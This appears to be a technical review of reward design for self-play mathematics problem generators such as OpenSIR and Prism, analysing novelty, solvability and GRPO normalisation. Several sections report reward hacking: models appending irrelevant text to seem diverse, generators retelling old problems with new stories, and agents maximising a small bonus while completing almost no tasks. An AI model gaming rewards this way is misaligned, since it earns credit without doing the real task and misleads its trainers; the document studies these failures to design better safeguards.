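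Distance is the cosine distance to the nearest problem in the pool. Length is the average length of the solver's solutions in thousands of tokens, up to a cap, and is meant to favour problems that take many steps. Format is 1 if the problem has the required layout. Solvability depends on the solve rate *s*:

$$\text{solvability} = 1 - 4.375\,|s - 0.7| \quad\text{for } 0.5 \le s \le 0.9,$$

and is zero outside that range. With eight attempts, four, five, six and seven matching answers score 0.13, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.23. Any other number scores zero.

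The gap between six and seven matching answers is 0.55, which is large compared with plausible differences in distance. In an example on the model card for OpenSIR's encoder, Linq AI Research's *Linq Embed Mistral*, two questions have cosine similarities of 0.74 and 0.79 with the passages that answer them, and about 0.30 with each other's passages. Switching from a matching text to an unrelated one changes the distance by about half a point. Two mathematics problems are probably more alike than two unrelated texts, and the distance to the nearest problem also shrinks as the pool grows. *MathAgent* (2026), which uses a different encoder, reports that the highest similarity approaches 1 in large sets of mathematics problems. A more distant problem with seven matching answers will therefore rarely beat one with six on solvability and distance alone.

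At the lower limit, by contrast, four matching answers score 0.125 and three score zero, so a problem with three can make up the difference by being 0.125 farther from the pool or by drawing solutions that are 125 tokens longer. Leaving out the format score, a problem with a solve rate of 0.75, a distance of 0.15 and solutions of 400 tokens would score 0.78 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 1.33. A problem with a solve rate of 0.375, a distance of 0.45 and solutions of 900 tokens would score nothing for solvability but 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 in total.

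OpenSIR can give a high total score to a problem with a low solve rate, which can be useful. Late in training, its generator wrote a valid optimisation problem and a valid calculus problem, each with a solve rate of 0.375. Kwan and colleagues report that advanced problems of this kind still earned high total scores through long solutions and large distances, and they credit these rewards with drawing the generator into new areas. But a flawed problem on which three answers happen to agree can earn the same rewards. It can also reach the solver, because OpenSIR trains the solver on the problems with the highest total scores and has no separate cut-off for the solve rate. The average solve rate still stayed at about 72%, close to the 70% target, so the other rewards didn't generally outweigh solvability.

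When the rewards are added together, their balance also depends on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) cites a review that calls cosine similarity uncalibrated and warns that a threshold learned for one model may not suit another. A weight may not carry over either. If a second encoder gave distances half as large for the same problems, the same weight would give novelty half the influence.

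### Multiplying the rewards

Prism multiplies instead. If *p* is the solve rate and *d* is the rarity score of the problem's cluster, the reward is

$$r = z(p)\,(1 + 5d), \qquad z(p) = 1 - \frac{|p-0.75|}{0.4} \quad\text{for } 0.5 \le p \le 0.9,$$

with *z*(*p*) = 0 for any other solve rate. A problem outside the range earns nothing, however rare its cluster is. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* gives this as the main reason for the design: rarity should amplify the difficulty reward and never replace it.

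Inside the range, however, rarity has more influence than difficulty, because rarity can multiply the reward by as much as six, while difficulty changes it by a factor of at most 2.7. A problem at *p* = 0.5 in an empty cluster has *z* = 0.375 and *d* = 1, so it earns 0.375 × 6 = 2.25. A problem at the ideal *p* = 0.75, in a cluster with five times the mean count, has *z* = 1 and *d* = 0.007, so it earns about 1.03. The ideal problem earns less than the first once its cluster has more than about 1.4 times the mean count.

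Prism's cut-off is also abrupt. Over eight attempts, one more matching answer can raise the solve rate of a problem in an empty cluster from 0.375 to 0.5, and its reward from 0 to 2.25. In OpenSIR, the same change adds 0.125 to the reward. Prism's rule protects better against nonsense, but near the cut-off its reward depends heavily on chance.

The weight of 5 came from a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

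| Weight on rarity | Solver's accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.32 |
| 3 | 79.80 |
| 5 | 81.02 |
| 8 | 78.80 |

According to the paper, a weight of 1 is too weak to overcome the generator's tendency to produce familiar problems, while a weight of 8 makes it favor obscure clusters at the expense of quality. The explanation for 8 is plausible, but the explanation for 1 doesn't fit the paper's other results. Versions with no rarity reward scored 79.12 and 79.60, so a weak reward apparently did worse than none. Chance could explain much of this pattern. The standard error of an accuracy near 80% on 500 problems is about 1.8 points, although comparing models on the same problems removes some of that noise. The test is weak evidence that 5 is the best weight, and it used only one 4-billion-parameter base model.

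### Is multiplying better?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, though they study answers to everyday requests rather than generated problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give good and varied answers, and scored variety with a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. On AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, the model won 55.2% of comparisons when trained on quality multiplied by variety, 53.2% when the two were added, and 48.7% when trained on quality alone. On a test of variety, it averaged 5.49 distinct answers with multiplication, 5.23 with addition, and 2.08 with quality alone. Adding did slightly better than multiplying on two other quality tests.

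So the choice between adding and multiplying the rewards made little difference once both were on a common scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues standardised the rewards before adding them, and they prefer multiplication mainly because it avoids that step and leaves no weight to tune. Their experiment doesn't settle the choice for problem generators, because they could score quality with a trained reward model, while a generator's quality score often depends on whether eight guesses at the answer agree.

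The evidence is stronger for withholding an easy reward until a harder condition is met. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn than accuracy, and the models maximised it first. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, reducing the weight on brevity to three quarters or one half changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues then rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own variant of it, though GRPO's accuracy fell slightly on some easier tests. Novelty is like brevity in that a generator can increase it without doing the harder part of the task.

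Other recent generators also multiply reward terms, but for different purposes. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards problems that move the solver towards a set of reference tasks. When the prompt included the seed problem behind a reference task, the generator learned to copy the seed. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor suppressed the copying. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) multiplies a solve-rate reward by a judge model's score for relevance and clear wording, so a badly written problem gets little reward even if its solve rate is suitable.

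### How low a solve rate to accept

OpenSIR and Prism set the lower limit at 0.5. Kwan and colleagues tested this choice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with three lower limits while keeping the upper limit at 0.9. They sampled 300 problems from each trained model and had GPT-5, a much stronger model, answer each problem eight times. They counted a problem as valid if GPT-5's most common answer matched the solver's.

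| Lower limit | Valid problems (%) | GPT-5's solve rate (%) | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.82 | 89.82 | 29.57 |
| 0.3 | 52.32 | 81.38 | 27.81 |
| 0.1 | 42.31 | 78.31 | 25.97 |

The untrained model averaged 25.58, so lowering the limit to 0.1 removed nine tenths of the benefit of training. The problems became somewhat harder for GPT-5, but many more of them had unreliable answers.

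Lowering the bottom limit from 0.5 to 0.1 changes two things at once. It allows problems that the solver fails more often, and it moves the highest-scoring solve rate from 0.7 to 0.5, because the solvability score peaks halfway between the limits. The generator is then rewarded most for problems on which answers agree less. The two changes together were harmful, but the test can't separate their effects. The results also help explain why OpenSIR and Prism aim for solve rates above the one half that R-Zero targets, since a majority vote is less trustworthy when only half the votes agree.

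Validity in this test is also different from whether the question is sound. By the end of ordinary training, Kwan and colleagues judged 47 of 50 sampled problems to be sound, but GPT-5 agreed with only about 71% of the reference answers. Many questions were apparently clear, but the solver's most common answer to them was wrong. These questions can pass even a strict limit on the solve rate if the solver keeps making the same mistake.

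The limit also excludes good problems. One OpenSIR problem that Kwan and colleagues class as valid is to find how many people a company hires in two years if it hires 10 per quarter and the number rises by 10% each quarter. The answer is the sum of a geometric series, but the solver kept making mistakes with the powers. In the attempt printed in the paper, it calculates 10 × 1.1³ as 13.21 instead of 13.31, adds the terms incorrectly and answers 119. The solve rate was 0.125, the same as for the interest problem with no interest rates. Kwan and colleagues conclude that the solvability reward discourages topics the solver is bad at, although these may be the topics it most needs to practise.

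The example's wording is ambiguous. If the company hires 10 people in the first quarter, the total is about 114, but if the first increase applies immediately, it is about 126. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the question rather than the solver's arithmetic, and the solve rate can't separate these causes.

A separate check on validity could distinguish problems that are hard for the model from invalid ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator to write optimisation problems, such as planning production under limited resources. Optimisation software tests whether each problem has a definite best solution, and the generator gets no reward if it doesn't. The method depends on software that can solve the problems, which is available for this narrow field but not for mathematics problems in general.

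### How GRPO changes the size of a bonus

The weights in these formulas only partly determine how strongly novelty affects training. Like standard GRPO, OpenSIR divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the same difference in distance can have very different effects in different groups.

In a hypothetical group of four problems, the distances are 0.14, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.20. If the first two problems have solve rates of 0.75 and the others 0.25, the rewards, ignoring length and format, are 0.92, 0.98, 0.14 and 0.20. Their standard deviation is 0.39, so the 0.06 gap in distance changes the advantage by only 0.15. In a second group with the same distances but solve rates all at 0.25, the rewards are just the distances. Their standard deviation is 0.03, so the same gap changes the advantage by 2, about 13 times as much. Cutting the weight on distance to a tenth would not change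 the advantages in the second group, because the gap and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. In the first group, most of the standard deviation comes from solvability. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes this effect for large-scale rewards in general.

Novelty therefore has the most influence when every problem in the group has failed the solvability test, which is when it is most likely to favour nonsense. OpenSIR partly guards against this by training the generator on the groups whose scores vary most. A group with both good and bad problems will usually vary more than a group of failures, unless the failures differ greatly in solution length. A multiplied reward avoids the problem entirely, because all the rewards in a group of failures are zero and so are the advantages.

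*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how damaging this effect can be. Wang trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step tasks, including simulated household chores, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Many groups contained only failed attempts, so the bonus determined their advantages. On the household tasks, the models learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Training collapsed at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level reached without the bonus. Wang's bonus rewards predictability, the opposite of novelty, but the arithmetic is the same for any small bonus.

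Removing the division isn't always safe. It helped in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49. But when Liu and colleagues removed it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. With the division, it had followed the format 76% of the time. A likely reason is that the division had been magnifying a small but useful reward. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* gives a GRPO formula for Prism that subtracts only the mean, without the division. Raising Prism's weight on rarity from 1 to 8 also raises the largest possible reward from 2 to 9. Because larger rewards can then produce larger updates, the test of that weight may partly reflect stronger updates relative to the penalty for drifting from the earlier model.

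Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep the division but add novelty after it. Their method rewards novel answers to a given problem, not novel problems. If *A*ᵢ is an answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, the new advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i + \gamma\, b_i,$$

where *b*ᵢ is one minus the answer's highest cosine similarity to other correct answers to the same problem, from the current group and a small memory of recent ones. An incorrect answer gets *b*ᵢ = 0, so a wrong answer can't gain by being unusual.

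The order matters most when every answer is correct. Suppose a group has two correct answers with novelty scores of 0.10 and 0.12. If novelty is added before the division, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if one answer were wrong and the other right. If it is added afterwards with γ = 1, their advantages are 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference stays small. Hu and colleagues make this argument with a derivation. Their ablations vary the weight and the kind of novelty score, but not whether novelty is added before or after the division.

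They tested the weight γ on Qwen3-1.7B, with a second technique for hard problems switched on throughout. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with γ = 0, 48.2% with 0.5, 52.0% with 1 and 41.6% with 5. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts followed the same pattern, at 65.2%, 68.2%, 73.2% and 60.9%. The largest weight lowered accuracy even though only correct answers received the bonus. At γ = 5, differences in novelty between correct answers can affect the reward more than the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

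A problem generator could use the same order of steps, with a range of acceptable solve rates in place of the test for correctness. Normalisation doesn't cancel a bonus added afterwards, even when every problem in a group receives it. With a single fixed prompt like R-Zero's, a group of new problems would therefore get more reinforcement than an equally solvable group of repeats.

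## How can the reward rise without any new topic?

All of these designs assume that a repeated problem has an embedding close to the original's. When it doesn't, a generator can earn the novelty reward with a problem that is valid and suitably hard but contains no new mathematics. It can put an old method into a new story, add irrelevant text, alternate between a few distant topics, or return to an old topic that the program no longer compares with new problems.

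Researchers have observed each of these, but only in models rewarded for varied answers or in generators penalised for shared wording. OpenSIR, Prism and R-Diverse use embeddings to reward or penalise generators, but none includes a controlled test of whether the generator learned to game the embeddings by rewording. This risk is plausible for problem generators, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

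### A new story for an old method

Suppose a farm has 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs in total, and the question is how many there are of each. A second problem has 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels. If *x* counts the chickens or motorcycles and *y* the rabbits or cars, both problems give

$$x+y=20,\qquad 2x+4y=56.$$

Halving the second equation gives *x* + 2*y* = 28, and subtracting the first leaves *y* = 8, so *x* = 12. A solver that can do the animal problem can also do the vehicle problem, and practising on both teaches it little more than practising on one.

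Now suppose a farmer with 12 chickens and 8 rabbits wants to take 3 chickens and 2 rabbits to a show. There are 220 ways to choose the chickens and 28 ways to choose the rabbits, which gives 6,160 possible selections. This problem has the same animals as the first but needs a different method.

A reward for new topics should favour the selection problem over the motorcycle problem, but an encoder that goes mainly by subject matter would do the opposite. The solve rate wouldn't correct this, because the problems about legs and wheels should be about equally hard. Many other stories would also work, such as spiders and beetles or tables and three-legged stools, and each could earn a bonus under OpenSIR's rule until the pool held something similar. Under Prism's rule, a new story helps only if it moves the problem into a less visited cluster.

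Li and colleagues, who use a similar pair of stories to explain the risk, also print repeats from their own generated problems. One asks for the number of ways to paint ten houses in a row in three colours so that no neighbours match. There are three choices for the first house and two for each of the others, which makes 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536. Another has a mayor, 20 houses and ten colours, and the same reasoning gives 10 × 9¹⁹. (The problem also calls each house's colour "unique", which would make the task impossible if taken literally.)

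Other repeats change only the numbers. Three problems ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. The numbers are 3, 4 and 5 in the first problem, 5, 7 and 11 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. The answers are 3, 20 and 54. An encoder would probably place these problems close together because their texts are nearly identical, so a repeat with a changed story is harder to detect.

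Li and colleagues present these examples as repeats that a penalty on shared wording misses. They also trained a version of R-Diverse that compares problems without first turning them into programs. This comes closer to testing ordinary text embeddings, but they report only the solver's accuracy, not how many reworded repeats the generator wrote.

### Why an encoder may go by the story

Encoders usually learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or two phrasings of the same sentence. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, use a common form of this training. For a batch of *N* pairs, the loss for text *a*ᵢ with partner *b*ᵢ is

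$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(20\cos(a_i,b_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(20\cos(a_i,b_j)\big)},$$

where the cosines are between the texts' embeddings. The loss is small when a text is much closer to its own partner than to the other texts in the batch. If the similarity is 0.8 with the partner and 0.5 with one other text, the fraction is 0.998 and the loss is about 0.002, so the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from that comparison.

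In a general collection, most of the other texts in a batch are about something else, so the encoder can pick out a text's partner by vocabulary alone. It rarely has to separate two problems about the same animals, and it doesn't have to place a problem about chickens near one about motorcycles unless the training data pairs them.

The usual tests of encoders don't expose this gap. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026), in *SABER-Math*, note that general benchmarks mainly measure shared topics, rephrasing and whether a passage contains an answer. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, say that wording and meaning change together in most benchmarks, and that encoders trained with such benchmarks in mind learn to link the two.

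However, a network can learn to group problems by method. *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures* (2021) examined a BERT language model for solving word problems, using 20 pairs of problems with similar wording but different equations and 20 pairs with the same equation in different settings. The pairs with similar wording had high similarity in the model's early layers. In deeper layers, their similarity fell and that of the pairs with the same equation rose.

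### How encoders did on mathematics problems

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on disguised olympiad problems. A language model wrote equivalent versions of each problem at three levels of disguise, along with near misses that keep the wording but change the mathematics. One original problem is to find every whole number *n* such that adding 1 to any divisor of *n* gives either a prime or another divisor of *n*. In the heavily disguised version, a theatre manager arranges *n* seats in rows. The near miss reads almost like the original but has different divisibility conditions.

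Seven encoders ranked 117,088 texts by cosine similarity to each of about 15,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems whose equivalent version was among the ten closest texts.

| Encoder | Light disguise | Medium disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 92.1 | 87.2 | 36.9 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 86.9 | 81.9 | 15.6 |
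| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.1 | 65.5 | 5.7 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 | 89.8 | 62.1 | 3.7 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 3.6 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 69.7 | 64.1 | 2.2 |

The heavily disguised version ranked first at most 0.01% of the time. That figure exaggerates the encoders' weakness, because the heavily disguised version has to outrank all the lighter versions and near misses in the collection. The top ten is a fairer measure because it has room for several of these. The best encoder still placed just over half of the heavily disguised problems in the top ten, and the older encoders placed very few.

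This suggests that rephrasing a sentence would raise a novelty reward only a little, while inventing a theatre could raise it much more. The size of the increase depends heavily on the encoder, and neither this test nor the one by Ye and colleagues included Linq Embed Mistral, the encoder OpenSIR uses.

Rashid and Kellis repeated the test with 500 of the problems and checked which text came first in each failure. In 84% to 98% of failures, depending on the encoder and the disguise, it was a near miss written for the same problem. In one case, a copy with a single inequality reversed had a similarity of 0.860 to the original, while an equivalent problem with renamed variables had 0.821. Under a nearest-distance rule with only the original in the pool, the renamed problem would earn 0.179 and the reversed one 0.140, even though only the reversed one has different mathematics.

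A larger encoder didn't clearly help. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked 21.0% of the heavily disguised versions in the top ten in this smaller sample, compared with 36.9% for the 4-billion-parameter version in the full test. The near misses were written to be confusing, so none of these rates estimates how often a generator would happen to produce a rewording that raises the reward.

Rashid and Kellis found the same tendency outside mathematics, in records of simulated household tasks. Given an instruction such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, an encoder had to find a record of the same procedure. When records with any object counted, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top choice was right 75.4% of the time, against 16.9% by chance. When the record had to involve a different object and a different destination, its accuracy fell to 11.0%, against 14.1% by chance. DQO's default encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2,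 scored 6.8% on the same test. With only 118 instructions, noise could explain why the larger encoder scored below chance, but not its drop from 75.4%.

Ye and colleagues tested encoders on 270 pairs of equivalent statements from graduate-level mathematics, each pair written in the language of different fields. For example, the identity map is defined in set theory as the map that sends every element to itself, and in category theory as an arrow that changes nothing when combined with another arrow. The best existing encoder ranked the equivalent statement first in 25.0% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 17.0%. The statements' embeddings mostly clustered by field.

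The encoders still captured some of the mathematics. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the equivalent statement was on average the 16th closest of more than 500, so a novelty reward based on this encoder would probably reflect part of the similarity. Ye and colleagues then trained it on formal and informal versions of the same theorems, which raised its score from 17.0% to 27.2%. But the encoder became worse at some other tasks, including finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum.

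Georgiev and colleagues report more encouraging results. They built a test from 283,000 mostly high-school problems, with 1,000 queries and 150 candidates for each, and had a language model judge how closely each candidate was related to its query in ideas and methods. Encoders trained for reasoning did best, followed by recent general-purpose ones, and both groups did far better than older encoders. The results also held on a duplicate-finding task. However, all the encoders did poorly on algebra and calculus, where problems contain more symbols. Choosing a better encoder should therefore reduce the reward for new stories, though probably not remove it.

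### Irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues observed a cruder exploit while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DQO, their method for rewarding varied answers. The model was solving school math problems from GSM8K, and at first the quality reward checked only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then keep writing. In one response, after working out that a girl had 110 coins, it went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digits of sums of powers of 5. The correct answer earned the quality reward, and the extra text made the response's embedding less like the others in its group.

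Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. The additions then became superficially related to the prompt. In one response, the model correctly found that Bobby's breaks at work came to 5 hours a week, then made up and solved an unrelated problem about how long Bobby had to walk his dog.

In systems like R-Zero, the program takes only the question between two markers, so a problem generator has to put the extra text inside the question. For instance, it could add that the farm lies beside a river flowing at 3 kilometres an hour. The equations would stay the same, and a solver could still reach the reference answer. The distraction might even lower the solve rate of an easy problem into the range that earns the highest reward.

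Whether generators do this under an embedding reward is unknown. R-Zero's questions grew much longer during training, but its penalty compares words rather than embeddings, and the extra length may have had other causes.

### A few distant topics

The next weakness comes from the formula rather than the encoder. Chen and colleagues asked a model to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They trained it in three ways: with the quality reward alone, with a bonus for the average distance between answers, and with DQO's determinant, which measures the volume that the answers' embeddings span. They then drew 100 recommendations from each trained model.

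| Training | Different cities | Two most frequent | Chance that two random picks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| Average distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 62% |
| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22 | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the counts. The bonus for average distance stopped the model from recommending Tokyo almost every time, but two cities then made up 85% of its answers. An average distance doesn't penalise this kind of clustering. With the determinant, the model recommended more cities, but two of them still made up 67% of the answers and seven appeared only once.

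A generator could exploit an average in a similar way by alternating between topics such as circle geometry and card probabilities. Nobody has reported this for a problem generator with an embedding reward. The city test also used only one simple prompt and 100 draws per model.

### Old topics in a new batch

If the program compares problems only within a batch, a generator can repeat a problem in a later batch without disguising it. The problems that Li and colleagues print include three versions of one question: how many arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS have no two vowels next to each other. The versions differ by a few words, so a penalty on shared wording might well have caught them in a single batch, but they came from different rounds.

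Li and colleagues also measured this kind of repetition in R-Zero. For each new problem, they retrieved the three most similar problems from earlier rounds and asked GPT-4o whether the new one duplicated any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training.

The level of these figures depends on a strict definition, because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Part of the rise may also be automatic, because the store of earlier problems grows each round and a new problem has more chances to match one. That can't be the whole explanation, since the share fell under R-Diverse, whose store also grows.

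This evidence comes from a generator with a word-overlap penalty. An embedding penalty that compares problems only within a batch would also miss repeats from earlier batches. Keeping earlier problems in the comparison pool lets the penalty catch close copies, but not old problems retold with new stories.

### Safeguards that keep the same measure

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, describe several safeguards in a method called DIVER. It rewards varied answers to a mathematics problem, and it measures variety by word overlap or by the formulas in each answer, not by embeddings. The safeguards would work with any measure, though. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and *d* is the answer's diversity score, the reward is

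$$r' = \begin{cases} r+\lambda\min(d,\sigma) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The bonus can't exceed a fixed cap σ before weighting, and its weight λ shrinks as training goes on.

When Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to incorrect ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. When they restricted the bonus to correct answers, a version that combined both diversity measures averaged 43.1 on mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7 for a GRPO baseline without the bonus.

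DIVER also includes a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem can't replace these safeguards. It treats the bonus as a sum of differences between the diversity scores of successive stages of an answer. Everything in this sum cancels except the score of the finished answer, so the total reward still depends on diversity. Without the restriction, and ignoring discounting, an incorrect answer with a diversity of 0.9 would receive a higher reward than a correct one with 0.1 whenever λ exceeded 1.25.

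A problem with an acceptable solve rate is the problem generator's equivalent of a correct answer. Requiring this removes much of the nonsense, but the motorcycle problem easily meets the requirement, as would many padded questions if the solver ignores the padding.

A cap on the bonus stops a generator from earning ever larger bonuses by writing stranger text. It also narrows the gap between the bonuses for rewording and real novelty. Suppose a reworded repeat is 0.18 from its nearest neighbour and a problem on a new topic is 0.50 away. Without a cap, the new problem earns 2.8 times the repeat's bonus. With a cap of 0.20, it earns only 1.1 times as much, and the repeat is probably easier to write.

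Shrinking the bonus's weight, λ, would make the bonus weakest in later rounds, which is when R-Zero's repetition got worse. The smaller weight may also have less effect than intended, because DIVER adds its bonus before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and that division cancels λ whenever all the answers in a group are correct.

Chen and colleagues removed irrelevant text in another way, by using a reward model to score the whole response instead of checking only the final answer. This requires a reward model that can recognise a poor response, and the balance between quality and variety still matters. When they cut the constant that softens DQO's determinant to a tenth of its usual value on a test of everyday instructions, the answers became much more varied, but their average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. For generated problems, a reward model could mark down padding,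 but a well-written problem about motorcycles would still deserve a high score.

A program could keep the encoder and still catch old problems retold with new stories by having a language model check the closest matches. Rashid and Kellis tested a version of this in which the encoder found the ten closest texts and a language model was asked to choose the one that needed the same method as the original. With candidates from gemini-embedding-001, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the heavily disguised version for about 25% of the problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for about 3%. The encoder alone did not rank that version first for any of the problems.

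These figures may understate how well both models catch repeats. The test counted a lighter version of the same problem as a wrong choice, but for a novelty reward, finding any equivalent problem would be enough. However, a language model can't catch a repeat that the encoder leaves out of the ten candidates, which happened with 45% of the heavily disguised problems in this test.

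## Does rewarding distance from past problems widen topic coverage?

OpenSIR provides the most direct evidence, because Kwan and colleagues trained the same model with and without a reward for distance from earlier problems. With the reward, the generator covered nearly twice as many mathematical concepts and the solver learned more. But this test used only one 3-billion-parameter model, it is unclear how to interpret the concept count, and the range of problems narrowed again in a longer run.

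The paper appeared in November 2025 with results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. A revised version uses seven and adds tests of general reasoning, so averages from the two versions aren't comparable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, scores 34.78 before training in the earlier version and 25.58 in the revised one.

### How OpenSIR works

OpenSIR starts with one problem, "What is 1+1?", and uses a single model to write and solve all the others. At each step, the program draws problems from the pool and puts each one in a prompt asking for a conceptually different problem whose answer is a number or mathematical expression. The model writes eight new problems for each prompt, which form a GRPO group. It then attempts each new problem eight times, and the reference answer and solve rate come from these attempts.

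The program scores the problems for solvability, solution length, distance from past problems and format. A single update then trains the model on a selection of its problems and answers. Kwan and colleagues ran this process for 200 steps on three H100 processors and repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

The prompt and the distance reward both encourage variety. The generator is prompted to write a problem unlike one example, while the reward depends on the whole pool. If the example is about geometry, a routine percentage problem follows the instruction but earns little distance reward once the pool contains similar problems. OpenSIR's examples also change from prompt to prompt, whereas R-Zero's generator always receives the same prompt.

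The encoder is Linq-Embed-Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model in the main ablation. Choi, Kim and colleagues built it for text retrieval, which means finding the texts that best match a query (*Linq-Embed-Mistral Technical Report*, 2024). They started from existing Mistral models and refined the training data, partly by selecting wrong matches for the encoder to learn from. In May 2024 it ranked first for retrieval on MTEB, a standard collection of tests for encoders. That makes it a reasonable choice, though such tests provide little evidence of how it handles a problem that puts an old method in a new story.

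Kwan and colleagues tested four models, including instruction models, which answer directly, and reasoning models, which first work through a problem at length. On the seven mathematics benchmarks, OpenSIR raised the average score by 3.6 points for the instruction models and 3.1 for the reasoning models. The reasoning models also gained at least 4.4 points on general reasoning tests, although all their training problems were mathematical.

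OpenSIR also did better than ordinary GRPO trained on more than 7,000 problems with human-written answers. Kwan and colleagues gave the solver the same number of problem-and-answer pairs in both cases, but OpenSIR's updates also included the generator's problems, so each used 512 outputs instead of 256. The comparison therefore controls for how much the solver practices, but not for total computation.

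### Training without the distance reward

These gains could come from any part of the design. To isolate the distance reward, Kwan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without it.

| Measure | Without the distance reward | With the distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct concepts | 3,328 | 5,914 |
| Mathematics average | 26.84 | 29.57 |
| General reasoning average | 14.52 | 17.02 |

Without the distance reward, the number of concepts fell by 44%. Training without it raised the mathematics average by only 1.3 points over the untrained model's 25.58, compared with 4.0 points with it. By this measure, about two thirds of the benefit of training depended on the reward.

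Removing the reward for long solutions, with everything else in place, lowered the mathematics average by 1.5 points, to 28.09. Added to the 2.7 points lost without the distance reward, that makes 4.2 points, more than the whole gain from training. The two rewards evidently depend on each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

The version without the distance reward also kept the prompt that asks for a conceptually different problem, so the ablation measures only what the reward adds to that prompt. With the prompt alone, the generator still covered 3,328 concepts. In a system with a fixed prompt, the same reward might add more variety because there is less to begin with, or it might add less because the generator tries fewer unusual problems that the reward could reinforce.

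Results in the earlier version help separate the effect of the distance reward from the effect of training the generator. On that version's five benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 34.78. Training only the solver role raised the average to 35.89, training both roles without the distance reward raised it to 36.45, and the full method raised it to 38.42. Training the generator added about half a point without the distance reward and about 2.5 points with it. The three runs of the full method averaged between 38.32 and 38.51, so differences between random seeds probably don't explain the gap of nearly 2 points between training both roles with and without the reward, though runs without it could vary more.

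It is less clear that wider topic coverage caused the gain in accuracy. The model uses the same weights to write problems and to solve them, so rewarding it for writing a calculus problem also changes the weights it later uses to solve one. The problems were also harder by step 200. The untrained model's solve rate on them was 0.48 at the start, 0.58 at step 80, and 0.32 at step 200. A cleaner test would be to save the problems from the runs with and without the distance reward, match the two sets for difficulty, and train a fresh copy of the original model on each.

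### What the concept count measures

The 5,914 figure is the number of distinct concepts across all of training. The earlier version includes a prompt for the generator to name at most three concepts needed to solve each problem, and the count most likely comes from these labels. If so, the generator supplied the labels used to measure its own variety.

A count of this kind has one clear advantage over embeddings, since changing a problem's story shouldn't add a concept. The chickens-and-rabbits problem and the motorcycles-and-cars problem should both get a label such as "systems of equations".

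The count depends on how the program treats synonyms. Kwan and colleagues compare the concepts in a new problem with the set of all earlier ones. Their published formula has no step for merging synonyms, so "geometric series" and "geometric progression" count as two concepts unless the program merges them first. The total of 5,914 is also much larger than the number of topics in a school syllabus, so many labels are probably synonyms or very fine distinctions. The comparison would still hold if synonyms inflated both totals by the same factor, but a generator that learns to vary its wording may also vary its labels, which would exaggerate the effect of the reward.

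The total also doesn't measure how evenly the generator covers the concepts, because a label that appears once in 200 steps counts as much as one that appears every few problems. A generator could cover thousands of concepts once each and still write most of its problems about percentages.

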